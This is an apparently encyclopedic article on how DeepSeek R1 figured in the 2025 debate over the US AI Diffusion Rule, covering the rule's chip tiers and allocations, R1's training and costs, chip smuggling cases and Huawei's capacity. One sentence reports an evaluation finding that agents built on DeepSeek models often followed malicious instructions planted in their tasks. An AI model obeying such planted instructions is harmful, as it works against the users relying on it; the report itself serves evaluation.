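# DeepSeek R1 in the debate over the Biden AI Diffusion Rule

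## The chip rule and the model: what each was

The AI Diffusion Rule was a United States regulation that extended export controls on advanced AI chips to the whole world. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls, issued it in the last week of Joe Biden's presidency under the formal name Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. DeepSeek R1 is a language model that the Chinese firm DeepSeek released in the same month. It is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its trained parameters and run them on their own hardware. Throughout 2025, people arguing about the rule often cited the model. Some took it as proof that Washington had to tighten controls on AI chips, and others as an example of what foreign customers would adopt if Washington did.

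BIS released the rule on 13 January 2025 and DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January, but the timing was a coincidence. R1 came too late to be a reason for the rule, and it was not a response to it either, since DeepSeek's own *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), published in December, already describes transferring reasoning skills out of a model in the R1 series. R1 became evidence about the rule in the months that followed, when the rule had been issued but exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of it. They never had to comply, because BIS announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. In November 2026 it restored the earlier licence requirements, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

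### What BIS required

The United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. A year later BIS extended those restrictions to other countries of concern, and to firms headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country, wherever they did business. The extension also covered Gulf states such as the United Arab Emirates, which wanted American chips and had close ties to China. The Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025), published the day the Diffusion Rule was released, traces the rule to the negotiations that followed. Officials spent months on one deal, in which the Emirati company G42 sold its stakes in Chinese firms and removed its Huawei equipment in exchange for access to Nvidia chips. They wanted a standard procedure to replace such negotiations.

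The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), required a licence for advanced chips going to any destination in the world, then relaxed that requirement by country, quantity and buyer. BIS measured quantity in total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100, the standard chip for training large models in 2023 and 2024, has a TPP of about 15,800. The requirement covered chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, along with some that had a lower TPP but high performance for their area.

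Eighteen partners were largely exempt: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. A company headquartered in one of them could buy unlimited chips for use there if it certified that it would not pass them on to outsiders or rent outsiders enough computing power to train a frontier model. For Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, BIS kept its existing policy of presuming that it would refuse applications.

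Everyone else, somewhere between 120 and 150 countries, fell in the middle. That group, often called Tier 2, took in India, Israel, Switzerland and nineteen of NATO's 32 members. A buyer there had several routes to American chips:

| Route | Limit | In H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, no licence | 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year | about 1,700 |
| Ordinary licences | 790 million TPP per country, total for 2025 to 2027 | about 50,000 |
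| The same, after security assurances between governments | up to twice as much | up to about 100,000 |
| National validated operator | 633 million TPP per company per country in early 2025, rising to 5.06 billion in 2027 | about 40,000, rising to 320,000 |
| Universal validated operator | shares of the company's worldwide computing power | no fixed number |

For small orders, the buyer signed a certificate and the seller notified BIS. For larger orders, the seller applied for a licence. BIS reviewed applications with a presumption of approval until the country reached its allocation, and would refuse them after that. The allocation limited how many installed chips a country could have over the whole three years, so lost, broken or resold chips made room for new ones. Chips that had arrived before 2025 did not count.

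Validated operators were data center companies that had passed a government review of their security and their ties to China. A company from a middle-tier country could apply for the national version of this status. BIS set the national version's limits about twelve months, or one generation, behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need. The universal version was open only to companies from the United States and the eighteen partners. Such a company could place at most 25 percent of its AI computing power outside those countries and at most 7 percent in any one middle-tier country. An American company also had to keep at least half in the United States.

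These percentages were less strict than they sound. A cloud company with the equivalent of a million H100s could have installed 70,000 of them in a single middle-tier country, more than that country's entire default allocation. None of those chips would have counted against the allocation, since the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* excludes validated operators' chips from the national total. The allocation was most restrictive for governments and local firms that wanted to own many chips without going through American validation.

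BIS added a second control, on the weights (trained parameters) of closed models, which developers do not publish. Anyone exporting the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10^26 computational operations would need a licence, which BIS would by default refuse for buyers from outside the partner countries. According to the Carnegie Endowment, no existing model met the threshold. The control did not cover open-weight models. BIS also exempted any closed model less capable than the best open-weight one, reasoning that nobody would steal a model if they could download a better one. It put no new restriction on using a model through an application programming interface (API), where the customer sends questions over the internet and the weights stay with the developer.

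### What DeepSeek built

DeepSeek made R1 by further training V3, a model it had released in December 2024. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token (a word or piece of a word), which saves much computation. Earlier models had used this "mixture of experts" design. An early outside review, *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), points to Google translation models from 2020 and the Mixtral language model of January 2024.

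The new part was the reasoning. Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe a first version, R1-Zero, that learned by reinforcement learning alone, with no human examples of how to reason. They gave the V3 base model a question with a checkable answer, such as a competition mathematics problem, and had it produce 16 attempts. A program scored each attempt for a correct result and a proper format. The training algorithm then compared each attempt with the others in its group:

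advantage = (score of this attempt − average score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Training made attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely, while a penalty term kept the model close to an earlier copy of itself. After 10,400 such steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, but its reasoning was hard to read and switched between English and Chinese. For R1, the team therefore began with a few thousand readable examples and then ran reinforcement learning. It next fine-tuned the base model on about 800,000 samples, most of them filtered output from the earlier stage, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

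The team compared the result with o1, the reasoning model that OpenAI had released in December:

| Test | V3 | o1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics, %) | 39.2 | 79.2 | 79.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming, %) | 36.2 | 63.4 | 65.9 |
| Codeforces (programming contests, rating) | 1134 | 2061 | 2029 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science, %) | 59.1 | 75.7 | 71.5 |
| Aider (code editing, %) | 49.6 | 61.7 | 53.3 |
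| SimpleQA (factual recall, %) | 24.9 | 47.0 | 30.1 |

R1 matched o1 in mathematics and contest programming but did worse in science and much worse in factual recall. The o1 scores come from OpenAI's own reports, because DeepSeek had trouble reaching o1 from mainland China. The two companies' test set-ups were separate, so differences of a point or two mean little. Chatbot Arena, a site independent of both companies' testing, ranks models by having people vote between anonymous answers. On 24 January, R1 shared first place there with o1 and a Google model in the ranking that corrected for style.

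DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell it, along with six smaller models trained on R1's output. The smallest runs on a laptop, but the full model needs a server full of data center chips.

### The chips and the $5.6 million

The $5.576 million cost figure that became attached to R1 is an estimate for V3. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips that Nvidia had made for the Chinese market. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* calculates the figure by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The report counts only the final training run and excludes earlier research and trial experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. The figure also leaves out the price of buying the chips and the pay of the people who used them.

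DeepSeek did not disclose the cost of the R1 stage until September 2025, when *Nature* published a longer version of the R1 paper. Guo and colleagues put it at 147,000 H800 hours on 512 chips, or $294,000 at the same assumed rent. Their cost table leaves out preparatory experiments on a smaller model, which they ran on A100s, an older Nvidia chip. The final runs of the two stages add up to about $5.9 million, but that total is a poor guide to what a competitor starting from nothing would have to spend.

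An H800 has the same TPP as an H100, so the V3 cluster comes to about 32 million TPP, roughly 4 percent of one middle-tier country's default allocation. A single buyer could have assembled it through small orders over two calendar years without applying for a licence. Training V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations by the usual rule of thumb (six operations per active parameter per token, over 14.8 trillion training tokens). That is a thirtieth of the threshold for closed weights, so R1 would have fallen outside that control even if DeepSeek had kept it closed.

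R1 appears to weaken two of the rule's assumptions. BIS had left open weights uncontrolled partly because it judged the best open models less powerful than the best closed ones, but a week later an open model matched o1 on some of the hardest reasoning tests. BIS had also treated training compute as a reasonable proxy for a model's capabilities, while acknowledging that better measures might emerge. The R1 training stage doubled V3's AIME score while adding about 5 percent to its chip-hours. If 2,048 chips are enough to train a model of this class, an allocation of 50,000 does not prevent such training in a middle-tier country. This could mean that the allocation was too generous or that it was pointless. The true requirement is larger than 2,048 chips for two months, however, because that figure omits research computing.

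### Two separate questions

Whether the United States should limit how many chips India, Poland or Brazil can buy is a separate question from whether its controls on China work. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) distinguished the two policies in its own text. The earlier controls rested on a finding that even small numbers of advanced chips are dangerous in the hands of certain military and intelligence services. The new limits concerned large numbers of chips going to everybody else, and BIS called them "a logical extension" of the old ones.

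R1 bears most directly on the first question, since a Chinese company trained it under the China controls, on chips from the Chinese market. The answer to that question doesn't settle whether the Diffusion Rule was justified, though much commentary on R1 addressed only that question and judged the rule by the answer. Someone who thinks the China controls failed might want to drop the caps on third countries as more of the same, or might consider them urgent because China gets around the controls through those countries. Someone who thinks the controls succeeded could see the caps as necessary to keep them working, or as an unnecessary burden.

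Using R1 to argue for or against the caps requires a further premise about the third countries. A supporter's argument requires that Chinese developers get a meaningful amount of computing power there, through diversion (chips passed on to forbidden users) or remote access (renting time in a foreign data center). BIS cited press reports of Chinese companies buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries. BIS also had a reason for the caps that had less to do with China, which was to keep the largest clusters and the most valuable weights in places where theft and misuse were less likely. An opponent's argument requires that buyers limited by the caps will find a Chinese substitute.

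The rule had supporters and opponents before R1 came out. On the day the rule was released, the Carnegie Endowment reported that Nvidia and Oracle had lobbied hard against it, and that industry critics expected it to hand most of the world market to Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent. Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, had praised the rule's approach. Administration officials answered the industry's warning by saying that China had no advanced chips to spare for export. That exchange was about hardware, but a week later any middle-tier country could also immediately download a Chinese model without an export licence.

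## The argument that R1 called for tighter global controls

The case for tightening gets from R1 to worldwide licensing in four premises:

1. DeepSeek built R1 on American chips that the early China controls let through.
2. More efficient training makes chips more valuable, since whoever has the most chips gains the most from it.
3. Chinese companies also get American chips through third countries.
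4. Licensing therefore has to cover the whole world.

Not everyone who drew a pro-control lesson from R1 accepted all four. Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay from the week after the release, defended the controls on China but did not mention caps for other countries. Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim, in RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), went further and credited the Diffusion Rule with addressing smuggling and Chinese data centers abroad. Anthropic made the fullest version of the argument in its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), sent to the Commerce Department in April. The company called the rule essential, opposed any pause, and wanted parts of it stricter. It had a commercial stake, since it competes with DeepSeek and depends on chips that were then in short supply. Its comment argued that caps abroad would keep new data centers in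 the United States and under American control.

### Chips that DeepSeek could buy legally

Lin and Heim write that DeepSeek acquired 10,000 A100s before the October 2022 controls and that the H800s it used for V3 complied with them. They say the Commerce Department recognized within a month that allowing the H800 was a mistake, but took until October 2023 to ban it. An earlier ban would have left DeepSeek with the H20, whose computing performance is 6.7 times lower. On paper, DeepSeek would have needed nearly 14,000 H20s to match its 2,048 H800s.

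Later evidence mostly fits DeepSeek's account. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, published in November 2026, uses a model's published weights to identify the hardware it was trained on. Training starts from random numbers whose pattern depends partly on the chip that generated them, and traces of that pattern survive in the finished model. V3's traces match Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes both the H800 and the banned H100, and the method cannot distinguish between the two. A separate calculation from V3's size and training data gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips, close to the number DeepSeek disclosed.

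The legality of DeepSeek's other chips is more doubtful. Amodei cites a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis that DeepSeek had about 50,000 Hopper chips, a mix of H800s, H20s and H100s. He reasons that any H100s must have been smuggled, though Nvidia maintained that DeepSeek's advances complied fully with the controls. Neither account links smuggled chips to R1's training. Nvidia may also have helped DeepSeek use its legal chips. John Moolenaar, the Republican head of the House China committee, wrote in a letter that Nvidia's technical support had improved R1's performance on H800s, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026).

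If DeepSeek bought R1's chips legally, R1 is evidence that the US was slow to write its rules for China, which a licence requirement for Poland or India would not have fixed. The weaker lesson that late controls give buyers time to stock up does apply to the Diffusion Rule. Anthropic used it to argue against postponing the rule, noting that Chinese companies had ordered $16 billion of H20s, about 1.3 million chips, before Washington restricted that chip in April 2025. This is a good reason to impose justified controls quickly, but it doesn't settle whether caps on middle-tier countries are justified.

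### Does efficiency make chips matter less?

John Villasenor drew the opposite lesson from R1 in Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025). He argued that the controls had driven Chinese engineers to more efficient methods by leaving them short of computing power, and that China would have both the methods and the hardware once it could make its own leading chips. Brookings lists Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft among its donors and says they do not influence its findings.

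Lin and Heim gave three replies to the claim that chip scarcity makes AI labs more efficient. First, they argued that efficiency improves everywhere, including at American companies with plenty of chips. Over twelve years, the computing power needed for a given result had halved about every eight months, a 262,000-fold reduction in total. Second, they argued that scarcity limits how many experiments a lab can run. If scarcity produced better research, small startups would lead the field instead of companies that had spent over $500 million on chips. Third, they argued that the controls had not had time to work, because DeepSeek already had its A100s and H800s.

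The point about timing is the strongest objection to Villasenor's argument, because a shortage that had barely begun can't have caused much. Amodei likewise wrote that DeepSeek was not substantially more constrained than American labs. The startup comparison is a weaker objection, because Villasenor needs to show only that scarcity turned DeepSeek's attention to efficiency. Even the Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek’s Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025), from a think tank that favors the controls, acknowledges some truth in that claim.

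The claim that the controls had barely affected DeepSeek is hard to reconcile with using DeepSeek as proof that they were working, but Anthropic came close to arguing both. In its April comment, it quoted DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, calling the chip embargo the company's main constraint. It also cited estimates by the research group Epoch AI that since late 2021 training compute had grown fivefold a year at American labs and only threefold at Chinese ones. That slowdown began almost a year before the first chip controls, so the controls can't be the whole explanation. The Foundation for American Innovation took the more consistent position that the controls would bind later. Chip generations take two to three years to develop and ship, and a fixed performance limit excludes more chips with each one.

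One argument for the second premise is that labs put their savings into better models. In Amodei's example, doubling efficiency cuts the cost of a model from $10 million to $5 million, but a lab that still spends $10 million gets a better model. In practice, labs have spent more. The Foundation for American Innovation compares this to Henry Ford finding a way to drive ten times farther on the same fuel, which would make oil reserves more valuable. Amodei also thought that V3 roughly fit the existing trend. Costs had been falling about fourfold a year, and he put V3 about a factor of two behind the leading American models of a year earlier, so training it for an eighth of their cost would have been normal.

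Reasoning models add to the demand for computing power because they produce long chains of thought for each question. Lin and Heim therefore wanted Washington to restrict the H20, whose fast memory makes it good for running models even though it is poor for training them.

These arguments are persuasive about who leads the field, but they give much less reason to think that controls can keep a particular capability out of reach. The Foundation for American Innovation expected models at the 2024 frontier to spread by default, with hundreds of open ones appearing soon. The premise that chips are becoming more valuable also has an awkward consequence, because a middle-tier country then loses more when it can't buy them and will pay more for an alternative.

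### The evidence on third countries

Remote access, the best-established route through third countries, was legal until BIS restricted it in November 2026, as NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) explains. In June 2025, Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025) described one case, citing a *Wall Street Journal* account of Chinese engineers who had flown to Malaysia with hard drives of data to build models on Nvidia chips there.

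The 2023 extension of the China controls already required a licence to buy chips through a foreign subsidiary, which BIS repeated in guidance in 2026 (Quartz, 2026). Trump officials feared that Chinese companies had nonetheless used subsidiaries to buy Blackwells, the generation of Nvidia chips after Hopper (Stanciuc, 2026). If they did, they got around a requirement that existed before the Diffusion Rule.

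In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a smuggling network dealing in at least $160 million of H100s and H200s, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025). A Houston company and its owner had pleaded guilty, Newsio (2025) reported, while two other accused men are presumed innocent unless convicted. The case proves that people smuggled AI chips to China. It's weaker evidence for worldwide licensing, because the company was American and exporting those chips to China was already illegal.

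Some of Anthropic's examples were weaker still. Its comment describes 53,000 banned chips that went to China through a South Korean company for $12 million. At about $230 each, a hundredth of the price of an H100, they are very unlikely to have been chips that the Diffusion Rule controlled. South Korea was also one of the eighteen partners that the rule largely exempted. Nvidia, which would lose sales under stricter rules, called smuggling "a drop in the bucket" in a statement quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*.

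American officials have made many allegations about DeepSeek but published little evidence for them. In June 2025 one told Reuters that DeepSeek had "large volumes" of H100s and had sought to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to evade the controls, the Taipei Times (2025) reported. The same official accused the company of seeking remote access to American chips in the region but declined to say whether it had succeeded in evading the controls, according to NDTV's *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls*. The Decoder later relayed a report that DeepSeek was training on thousands of smuggled Blackwell chips. In February 2026 another official said the Blackwells were at a data center in Inner Mongolia but would not say how DeepSeek had obtained them, according to ARY News' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026).

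Unemployment Labs published the first technical evidence, finding traces of Blackwell chips in both versions of DeepSeek's V4, released in April 2026. The match is far too strong to be chance, and the method correctly identified the chips for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. It detects which chip generated a model's starting weights, and it is reasonable to infer that the same kind of chip was used for training. It is still unknown where the chips were or how DeepSeek got access to them. If they were in Inner Mongolia, someone probably broke the China export controls, since exporting Blackwells to China requires a licence and nobody has reported one. If they were in Malaysia, DeepSeek may have rented them legally.

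The largest suspected case is Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company with facilities in Malaysia. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) cites earlier reporting that the company bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips in two years. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024. The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026) reports that in June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list and federal agents inspected the company on site, and that the Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. Stanciuc's *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (2026) relays Bloomberg's finding that Megaspeed still imported another $787 million of Nvidia chips after the cut-off.

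None of this proves that the chips went to China. When the two departments confirmed the investigation in November 2026, they referred only to criminal conduct "that may have occurred". Singapore's police had been investigating whether servers sent to Malaysia went on elsewhere. Evertiq reports that in February 2026 the police found insufficient evidence of an offence by Megaspeed's then chief executive, but warned her for giving inaccurate information about her role and barred her from returning to Singapore. Megaspeed denies any diversion and says inspections by BIS, the Malaysian trade ministry and Nvidia found no evidence of it, according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). Nvidia has called the allegations "debunked".

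### R1's cluster against the rule's limits

Measuring the chips in these cases against the rule's middle-tier limits (26.9 million TPP for small orders, 790 million for a country) gives a rough idea of what the rule could have stopped:

| Chips | TPP (millions) | Multiple of one buyer's yearly small-order limit | Share of one country's default allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1's reasoning stage (512 H800s) | 8 | 0.3 | 1% |
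| V3's training cluster (2,048 H800s) | 32 | 1.2 | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (estimated 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwells) | 80–100 | 3–4 | 10–13% |
| DeepSeek's reported 50,000 Hopper chips | up to 790 | up to 29 | up to 100% |
| Megaspeed's imports after the cut-off ($787 million) | 450–530 | 17–20 | 57–67% |
| Megaspeed's reported purchases ($4.8 billion) | 2,700–3,200 | 100–120 | 350–410% |

The V4-Pro estimate comes from Unemployment Labs and could be off by a factor of two or more in either direction. A Blackwell counts here as 40,000 TPP, based on the performance figures in Anthropic's comment. The Megaspeed rows convert dollars into chips at about $70,000 per Blackwell and $23,500 per H100. At those prices, the two chips provide similar TPP per dollar.

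Two front companies in a middle-tier country could have bought V3's cluster in one year without a licence, and four could probably have bought V4-Pro's. According to Anthropic, such orders would not have counted against the country's allocation.

This puts supporters of the rule in a difficult position. The rule was much too loose if Washington needed to prevent models like R1, but if only far larger clusters matter, R1 is weak evidence on whether the rule was needed.

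The better answer, given in Amodei's essay, is to accept that R1 was never the target. He wrote that he did not believe the controls were meant to keep a few tens of thousands of chips out of China. His concern was AI smarter than almost all humans, which he expected to require millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars. He argued that it is possible to hide a billion dollars of trade but hard to hide ten billion. A defender can add that a lab also needs chips for experiments and for serving users, and that DeepSeek's reported chips could have used up a middle-tier country's entire allocation.

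The rule would have made a difference for purchases as large as Megaspeed's. The company could not have bought so much through small orders, and would have had to go through licensing or the review for validated operators. But most of the $4.8 billion had probably shipped before the rule could have applied, since Nvidia says it stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, weeks after the rule's May compliance date.

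### Why worldwide?

Even if leakage through third countries is as large as officials suspect, a worldwide licence is only one remedy. Lennart Heim argued for it on a podcast recorded five days before R1 came out, *Janet Egan and Lennart Heim on the AI Diffusion Rule* (Frazier, Heim and colleagues, 2025). He said that chips sold to a neighboring country can cross the border into China or be used remotely from China, and that Washington therefore needs to watch both the chips and their users. He added that there were other ways to solve these problems.

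The Foundation for American Innovation called for a ban on H20 chip sales to China and a law, the Remote Access Security Act, that would let the Commerce Department control rented computing power. It also wanted to equip the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) better, with tools such as chip location checks and a whistleblower program. It presented these measures as reinforcing the Diffusion Rule, but noted that the ban and the law were simpler and aimed only at China. The government could also act against DeepSeek directly by adding it to the Entity List, a trade blacklist. An interagency committee approved the listing in 2025, but the administration held off to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing, according to the Miami Herald.

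Worldwide licensing adds a check on buyers who hide who they are. A front company in Malaysia with no visible Chinese owner needed no licence under the earlier controls. Under the Diffusion Rule, it would have needed one for a large order, and the seller would have had to notify BIS of a small one. This was Anthropic's main reason for supporting a global requirement, and it is a better one than anything about R1. But the exemption for small orders weakened the check. Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025) warns that smugglers could split their purchases into orders just under the limit of 1,700 H100s, worth about $40 million. The company asked for a lower limit and more money for enforcement.

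The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, disagreed about small orders. Its *Five Objectives to Guide U.S. AI Diffusion* (2025) endorsed the rule's security aims but warned that its complexity had alarmed foreign partners. CNAS wanted small quantities of chips to remain easy to buy, so that applications around the world would run on American technology. It would have kept cap-like limits for countries that could overtake the United States, such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. It also urged the U.S. government to match any revised rule to its capacity to enforce it. Enforcement capacity is a problem for Anthropic's proposal because a lower limit would expose more front companies but also send many more ordinary orders to BIS, which Lin and Heim described as "chronically underfunded and understaffed".

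## The argument that country tiers push buyers toward Chinese models and chips

Companies that sold chips and computing power abroad drew a different lesson from R1. Two weeks after the release, Ken Glueck, an executive vice president at the cloud company Oracle, argued in *America Last?* (2025) that limiting global supply would hold China back only if the American lead was large. R1 made him doubt that it was large enough. If customers couldn't get American technology, he wrote, they would turn to Chinese cloud providers running models like DeepSeek's. Spelled out, the argument is:

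1. Caps and uncertain licences leave middle-tier buyers short of American chips.
2. China can offer them substitutes.
3. Buyers who switch to Chinese technology stay with it.
4. The influence Washington loses this way matters more than the diversion it prevents.

Before R1 came out, Nvidia issued a statement opposing the rule and predicting that it would weaken American competitiveness. In February 2025 Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, wrote in *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep* that the rule would become a "gift to China's rapidly expanding AI sector". Barath Harithas of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, gave the most detailed version of the argument in *The AI Diffusion Framework*.

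The three companies had sales at stake. Nvidia earned more abroad than in the United States, according to Fortune (2025), and 17 percent of its revenue came from China. Harithas expected Oracle's planned $6.5 billion investment in Malaysia to exceed the rule's 7 percent limit for a single country. Microsoft had data centers in many middle-tier countries. Smith wanted to drop the caps but keep the security standards, which large American cloud companies could meet more easily than local competitors.

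### Would buyers have run short?

The default allocation of about 50,000 H100s was small compared with what some middle-tier countries planned to build. Harithas cites projections that Malaysia's data centers would grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027, with nearly half suited to Nvidia's most advanced chips. An H100 draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of server and cooling power, so 50,000 of them need about 70 megawatts.

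Harithas adds that the same allocation would cover only about 22,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s, or 13,000 GB300s. Those chips would have the same total computing power, so the lower counts make the cap sound tighter than it was. The main problem for buyers was that the cap stayed fixed while data centers elsewhere kept growing.

Supporters of the rule could reply that validated operators had much higher limits. The 320,000 H100s allowed to a national operator in 2027 would have used about 450 megawatts, so four such companies could have filled the AI part of Malaysia's planned capacity without the American cloud companies. Some of the demand also came from Chinese companies. Harithas expected ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, to lease 628 megawatts in Malaysia by 2027, and supporters of the rule wanted to restrict that kind of access.

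Harithas doubted that the reviews would go smoothly. Applicants needed approval from four government departments and had to reduce their dependence on Chinese suppliers, and owners would owe loan payments even while their data centers sat empty. He expected those owners to lease their buildings to American cloud companies. That would be bad for Malaysian firms, but it would tie the country more closely to American technology, at least at first.

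The rule also barred cloud companies from placing more than 25 percent of their AI capacity in middle-tier countries, or more than 7 percent in any one of them. Glueck calculated that a company using the full 7 percent in each country would reach the overall limit after about three and a half countries. If it did so in Malaysia, India and Brazil, it would have 4 percent left for some 140 others. This mattered more to Oracle than to the industry as a whole, which already had over three quarters of its AI capacity in the United States and the partner countries.

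In his May 2025 Senate testimony, *Winning the AI race*, Smith said that customers in middle-tier countries already feared losing access to American AI. He was speaking as their supplier, but the fear was reasonable, because a country that depends on licences can lose them. The first premise is strongest for governments and local companies that wanted to own many chips, and much weaker for those willing to rent from an American company.

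### Chinese models on American chips

R1 made the second premise credible for models, but adopting a Chinese model doesn't require buying Chinese chips. DeepSeek trained R1 on Nvidia hardware, and Microsoft offered it on its own cloud nine days after the release. R1's parameters take up about 671 gigabytes, slightly more than the memory of an eight-H100 server, so each running copy needs two servers. An Indian or Polish company could have ordered 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, enough to run about a hundred copies.

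The caps also gave buyers little direct reason to prefer a Chinese model. Switching to one would not give a company more chips. Under the rule, companies could still use American models over the internet and download open ones such as Meta's Llama.

Harithas saw two indirect ways the rule might still help China. One was the exemption for open weights, which gave developers in middle-tier countries a reason to publish large models. He doubted that many could use it, because they would have to rent the computing power to train such a model, and a cloud provider couldn't verify beforehand that they would publish the result. The other was that developers with few chips would concentrate on efficient open models, and China was offering good ones to build on. The second is more plausible, although developers with plenty of chips also like models that are cheap to run.

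### Who uses Chinese models?

Chinese models did spread quickly. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) counted downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. In the year to August 2025, Chinese developers' models accounted for 17.1 percent of downloads and American developers' models for 15.8 percent. Download counts include automated and repeated downloads and don't show how much anyone uses a model.

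The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported in September 2025 that downloads of DeepSeek's models had grown nearly 1,000 percent since January. It also compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, and the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost all of them. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those running on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. The center is part of a government that wants American models to win, but its results suggest that people chose DeepSeek for reasons other than quality.

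In January 2026, Microsoft estimated DeepSeek's market share at 89 percent in China, 56 percent in Belarus, 49 percent in Cuba and 43 percent in Russia. It also estimated that use in Africa was two to four times as high as in other regions, and cited DeepSeek's free chatbot as one reason. Belarus, Cuba and Russia are under American arms embargoes, and the leading American chatbot companies don't offer their services there. This supports the general idea that people turn to Chinese AI when they can't get American AI. But the unavailable products were chatbots, which the Diffusion Rule did not restrict.

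The rule's caps can't have caused this growth, because they never took effect. The announcement alone might have led some buyers to try Chinese models. But DeepSeek's app also reached the top of Apple's download chart in the United States, where the caps would not have applied. If anything, the growth suggests that dropping the tiers would not be enough to keep customers on American models.

### How many chips could Huawei export?

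When opponents of the rule warned about Chinese hardware, they mostly meant Huawei's Ascend chips, China's main alternative to Nvidia's. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official responsible for export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make just 200,000 Ascend chips that year and would deliver most of them within China, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). But he warned that China was catching up quickly.

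That figure now looks much too low. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made four times as many, partly from stockpiled and smuggled foreign components. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* had treated 800,000 chips as a "very aggressive" assumption for 2025, twice the highest public estimate, and still concluded that Huawei would fall far behind:

| Estimate | Year | Ascend chips | Computing power relative to Nvidia's output |
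|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | 2025 | 200,000 | not given |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 800,000 | not given |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 1.5 million | under 4% |
| Council on Foreign Relations, aggressive case | 2025 | 800,000 | about 5% |
| Council on Foreign Relations, aggressive case | 2026 | 2 million | 4% |
| Council on Foreign Relations, aggressive case | 2027 | 4 million | 2% |

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 2026 chip production will equal about 880,000 H100s. If Huawei exported every chip, it could match the default allocations of 17 or 18 middle-tier countries but would have none left for China. Glueck conceded that Chinese technology might be inferior for now but argued that customers could compensate by using more chips, though Huawei's shortage makes that difficult.

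Huawei's chips are more competitive for running models than for training them. According to Epoch AI's figures, the Ascend 950DT has about half the H100's arithmetic speed but comparable memory bandwidth, which often limits how fast a model generates text. At an assumed price of $20,000, it would offer as much bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's much faster B300. A government that wants to run a downloaded model for its own offices might therefore find the Ascend good enough.

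The chips are harder to get. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports that Huawei couldn't meet demand in September and had recently raised the price of the 950DT by 60 percent. DeepSeek alone planned to install at least 160,000 of these chips. Demand in China is still rising because the country's largest internet companies are moving money from Nvidia chips to domestic ones, according to Reuters' *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips after US curbs* (2026).

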